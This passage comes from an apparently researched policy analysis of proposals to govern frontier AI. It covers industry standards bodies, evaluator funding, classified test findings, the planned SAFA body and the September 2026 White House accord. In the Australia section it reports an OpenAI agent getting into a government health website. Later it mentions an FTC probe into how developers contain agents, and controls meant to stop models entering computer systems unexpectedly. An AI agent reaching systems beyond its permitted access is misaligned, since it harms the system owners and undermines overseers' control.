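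Thomas concedes that a determined person could still get a foreign model, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. His argument is reasonable for faulty products, but not for attacks that need only one person with a downloaded model. A hospital could check the register faithfully and still have its network broken into by someone who ignored the register.

| Question | Hassabis | Google and Bessent | Amodei's aviation model | Thomas |
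|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The standards body, at first with developers' help | An industry body under a federal supervisor, which would be the SEC in Bessent's plan | A government agency | An industry body with an independent majority; a supervisor approves the rules and can write its own |
| Who pays? | Mostly the industry | Probably the industry, as at FINRA | In aviation, mostly taxes on flying | Sellers of computing power, through a levy |
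| Who must comply? | Nobody at first; later, anyone who releases a frontier model in the US | Frontier developers, including foreign ones in Google's plan | In aviation, every manufacturer and airline | Developers above a compute threshold, and companies that offer foreign or open-weight models |
| Who checks? | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Not worked out | The agency, with help from manufacturers' employees | The body's examiners and the supervisor |
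| What happens to a company that refuses? | Nothing at first; later, it cannot release the model in the US | Not worked out | In aviation, its aircraft cannot carry passengers | The body can order more tests or monitoring; the supervisor can impose fines or suspend the model |

An ordinary government agency could in theory do everything Thomas wants, but Congress would have to let it pay some staff $1 million a year, collect fees from industry and skip many of the usual procedures for writing rules. Thomas points out that Congress has never given an agency all these freedoms, but has repeatedly given them to private bodies under supervision.

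### Industry money

Nguyen and colleagues compare developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before 2008. They propose separating three jobs that the other plans give to one body. Neutral funders would pay for the specifications that define what counts as safe or properly tested, with no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, such as RAND, a research organization, together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

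Thomas relies on the levy and the independent majority to prevent undue influence. FASB's compulsory fees are some evidence that a levy can help, but thousands of companies pay them, while an AI body might get most of its money from a few.

Neutral funding is also hard to find, and Nguyen and colleagues do not name a source. Congress could provide it but might cut it in any year's budget. Large foundations may have their own stake in the industry, as the OpenAI Foundation does through its shares in OpenAI. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed by law is probably more realistic, though the people who write the specifications should be kept separate from the companies that pay it.

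Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that developers promise funding and access to their models in the same agreement, for several years. This would work with either source of money. At present a developer can let an evaluator test one model and refuse access to the next. Under a joint agreement, it couldn't quietly withdraw access while still advertising its financial support.

### A voluntary start

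Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has objected to starting with voluntary reviews. The companies most likely to skimp on safety are also the least likely to join. Even a careful developer may leave when a review becomes expensive. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day, a 30-day wait for review would delay $300 million of sales, while a competitor outside the scheme could release its model immediately.

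Hassabis responds that the tests should be shown to work before they become compulsory. This is reasonable, because a bad compulsory test could block safe models and let dangerous ones through. But the power industry's standards stayed voluntary until after a major blackout. A voluntary period is easier to justify if the law sets an end date.

### Smaller companies and the "cartel" charge

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models for businesses, has accused the large developers of trying to form a cartel. It has reason to worry about rules written by its biggest competitors. If a safety review cost $5 million, it would equal 0.025% of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales, but 5% for one with $100 million. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the leading developers' safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors.

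Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, and Thomas would let any startup that builds a frontier model vote on the rules. Thomas adds that taking part costs very little compared with training such a model. These points largely answer Cohere's complaint, as long as the existing members do not control the frontier threshold, since they could set it just low enough to cover a fast-growing competitor.

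The objection is much stronger against a body that a few companies set up for themselves. Such a body would have no supervisor to stop its founders from moving the threshold, and excluded companies would have to rely on antitrust lawsuits.

### Secret findings

Unlike FINRA's examinations, some tests of frontier models will produce military secrets. For example, an evaluator might find a way for a model to shut down a power grid, which an attacker would want to know. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

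They propose to decide in advance how much of a dangerous result each group can see. The public would see ratings, the developer would receive confidential findings about its model, and only people with security clearances would see the most sensitive details. In the power grid case, the public might learn that the model was rated "high risk" for cyberattacks, while the developer learned which safeguards had failed. Only cleared officials could read the full attack instructions. A small group within the intelligence agencies would also tell the body about real threats, so that it could improve its tests without letting the government write them.

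Under this arrangement, officials could classify too much, including results that merely embarrassed a developer or the government. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want clear limits from the start. An outside reviewer with clearance could also check samples of the classified findings, but would need the power to order their release.

### Acceptance by allies

Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo have little reason to let an American body funded by American companies decide what is safe. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protecting funding for tests of issues such as privacy, which worry the public more than they worry security agencies.

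Events since September suggest that many governments want more than a seat on a standards body. That month, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration calling for binding government oversight of frontier AI to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. At a conference in October, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technology, called for certified independent auditors and for minimum standards for AI testing similar to those in accounting. At the same conference, Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, opposed handing cybersecurity to international institutions.

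On November 10 the Australian government announced plans for its own regulator, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly and publish their safety frameworks, or face "significant penalties". The same day, the government released a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. The review described OpenAI's disclosure as inadequate. The government has not published a draft law or a starting date for the regulator.

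Britain has so far taken a much softer approach. On December 4, King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace to an audience that included executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The principles ask developers and the companies that use their models to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National reports that they are not meant to shape future regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to present ideas for a regulatory coalition at the G20 meeting later that month.

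If allied governments had seats on an American body's board, they could see how it ran its tests, which might persuade them to use the results. They would probably still want to decide for themselves which models to allow.

### The three companies' own standards body

Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting in a working group since July to discuss a joint standards body, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Altman said the leading developers would have to create one even if the government did not support it. On September 15 OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was working with the other two companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the planned body as self-regulatory and modeled on FINRA.

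On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

The companies had first wanted a federal supervisor. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but it did not win enough support within the administration. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

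In the 1930s, American accountants had to agree among themselves on accounting rules to keep the SEC from writing them. AI companies in 2026 are under almost the opposite pressure. The government is waiting for an agreement, so a company that wants to avoid government rules has a reason to keep arguing.

SAFA would have four main jobs, according to 李's summary:

- support outside tests of models before release
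- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accredit auditors

The last of these could fill a gap in Illinois's audit law, which does not require auditors to be licensed. But developers would be helping to decide who was qualified to audit them. This would be an even weaker check than the accounting firms' reviews of each other before Enron collapsed.

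The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up and wanted SAFA to add more tests. It was also unclear who would have to take part. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's rules might cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide this, which is the power Thomas wants to keep from the industry.

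The companies were considering several people to run the body, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The companies had not yet approached everyone they were considering.

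These people would give SAFA credibility with both parties and with safety researchers, but some would bring conflicts of interest. METR evaluates frontier models, so Barnes could be advising a body that accredits METR or its competitors. Christiano would advise on rules for a company whose parent foundation he helps govern.

SAFA would follow FINRA's model, but without compulsory membership. As far as is known, a developer could leave SAFA and keep operating as before. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the industry can provide most of the money and staff for a standards body but cannot act as its own neutral organizer. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was also skeptical and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organization.

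There are still good reasons to try it. Even if SAFA only got three developers to report incidents in the same format, outsiders could compare their reports for the first time. A later law could adopt the format, as Congress did with the power industry's voluntary standards. But so far SAFA consists of a working group, a tentative name and a list of possible leaders. By early December the companies did not appear to have published a charter, named a chief executive or announced a budget.

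### Bills in Congress

Several bipartisan bills would impose some of the duties that a voluntary body cannot, including independent audits, incident reporting, evaluations before release and ways to suspend or shut down a dangerous AI system. Tam reports in *United States* that none had become law by late November. Thomas believes that only legislation could make membership compulsory, give a body's rules legal force and protect safety agreements from antitrust claims.

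He suggests that the president could start without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to approve a voluntary agreement among developers. The government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that follow CAISI-approved standards. This would give developers a financial reason to comply, but a company with few government customers could still ignore the standards.

### The White House accord

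The administration chose a much looser arrangement. On September 29 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it is formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had opposed the government's earlier plan, but their companies signed this one.

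The accord is only 308 words long, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post. It asks each company to take four steps:

- monitor what its models can do during training and after release
- give an internal team the job of verifying its controls
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- put a committee of its board in charge of the process

The text lists what companies "should" do and sets no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw it as a step toward a self-regulatory standard and in many ways a positive one, though it left important questions open.

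AI Central argues that the companies promised only what they were already doing. This is largely true of safety teams and board oversight, but the blog underrates the promise of an outside auditor. Developers had hired evaluators to test particular models, whereas an auditor would examine the company's controls. The blog makes a stronger point when it cites a line saying that the measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". If Congress codified them, the six companies would have helped write the law, and smaller developers would have to build the same internal structure at greater relative cost.

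The companies remained subject to existing law under the accord. On September 30 the Federal Trade Commission disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they contain their AI agents and disclose incidents. It planned to demand documents and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Such an investigation can force a company to answer questions, which neither the accord nor SAFA can do. But it starts after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't give developers a common standard for the next model.

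The accord became more specific on December 3, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. The White House said the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would also announce by then how they planned to monitor their models, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

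These are the first dates in the accord that outsiders can check. OpenAI arranged narrower evaluations in November, but it may need to hire another firm to meet the December deadline if the White House doesn't accept them as an audit.

The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start work without knowing what to check. The White House described the standards as "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. Two developers could then both report that they had met the accord's deadlines, even if one's auditor checked whether a monitor reviews every action an agent takes and the other's checked only whether the company has a monitoring policy.
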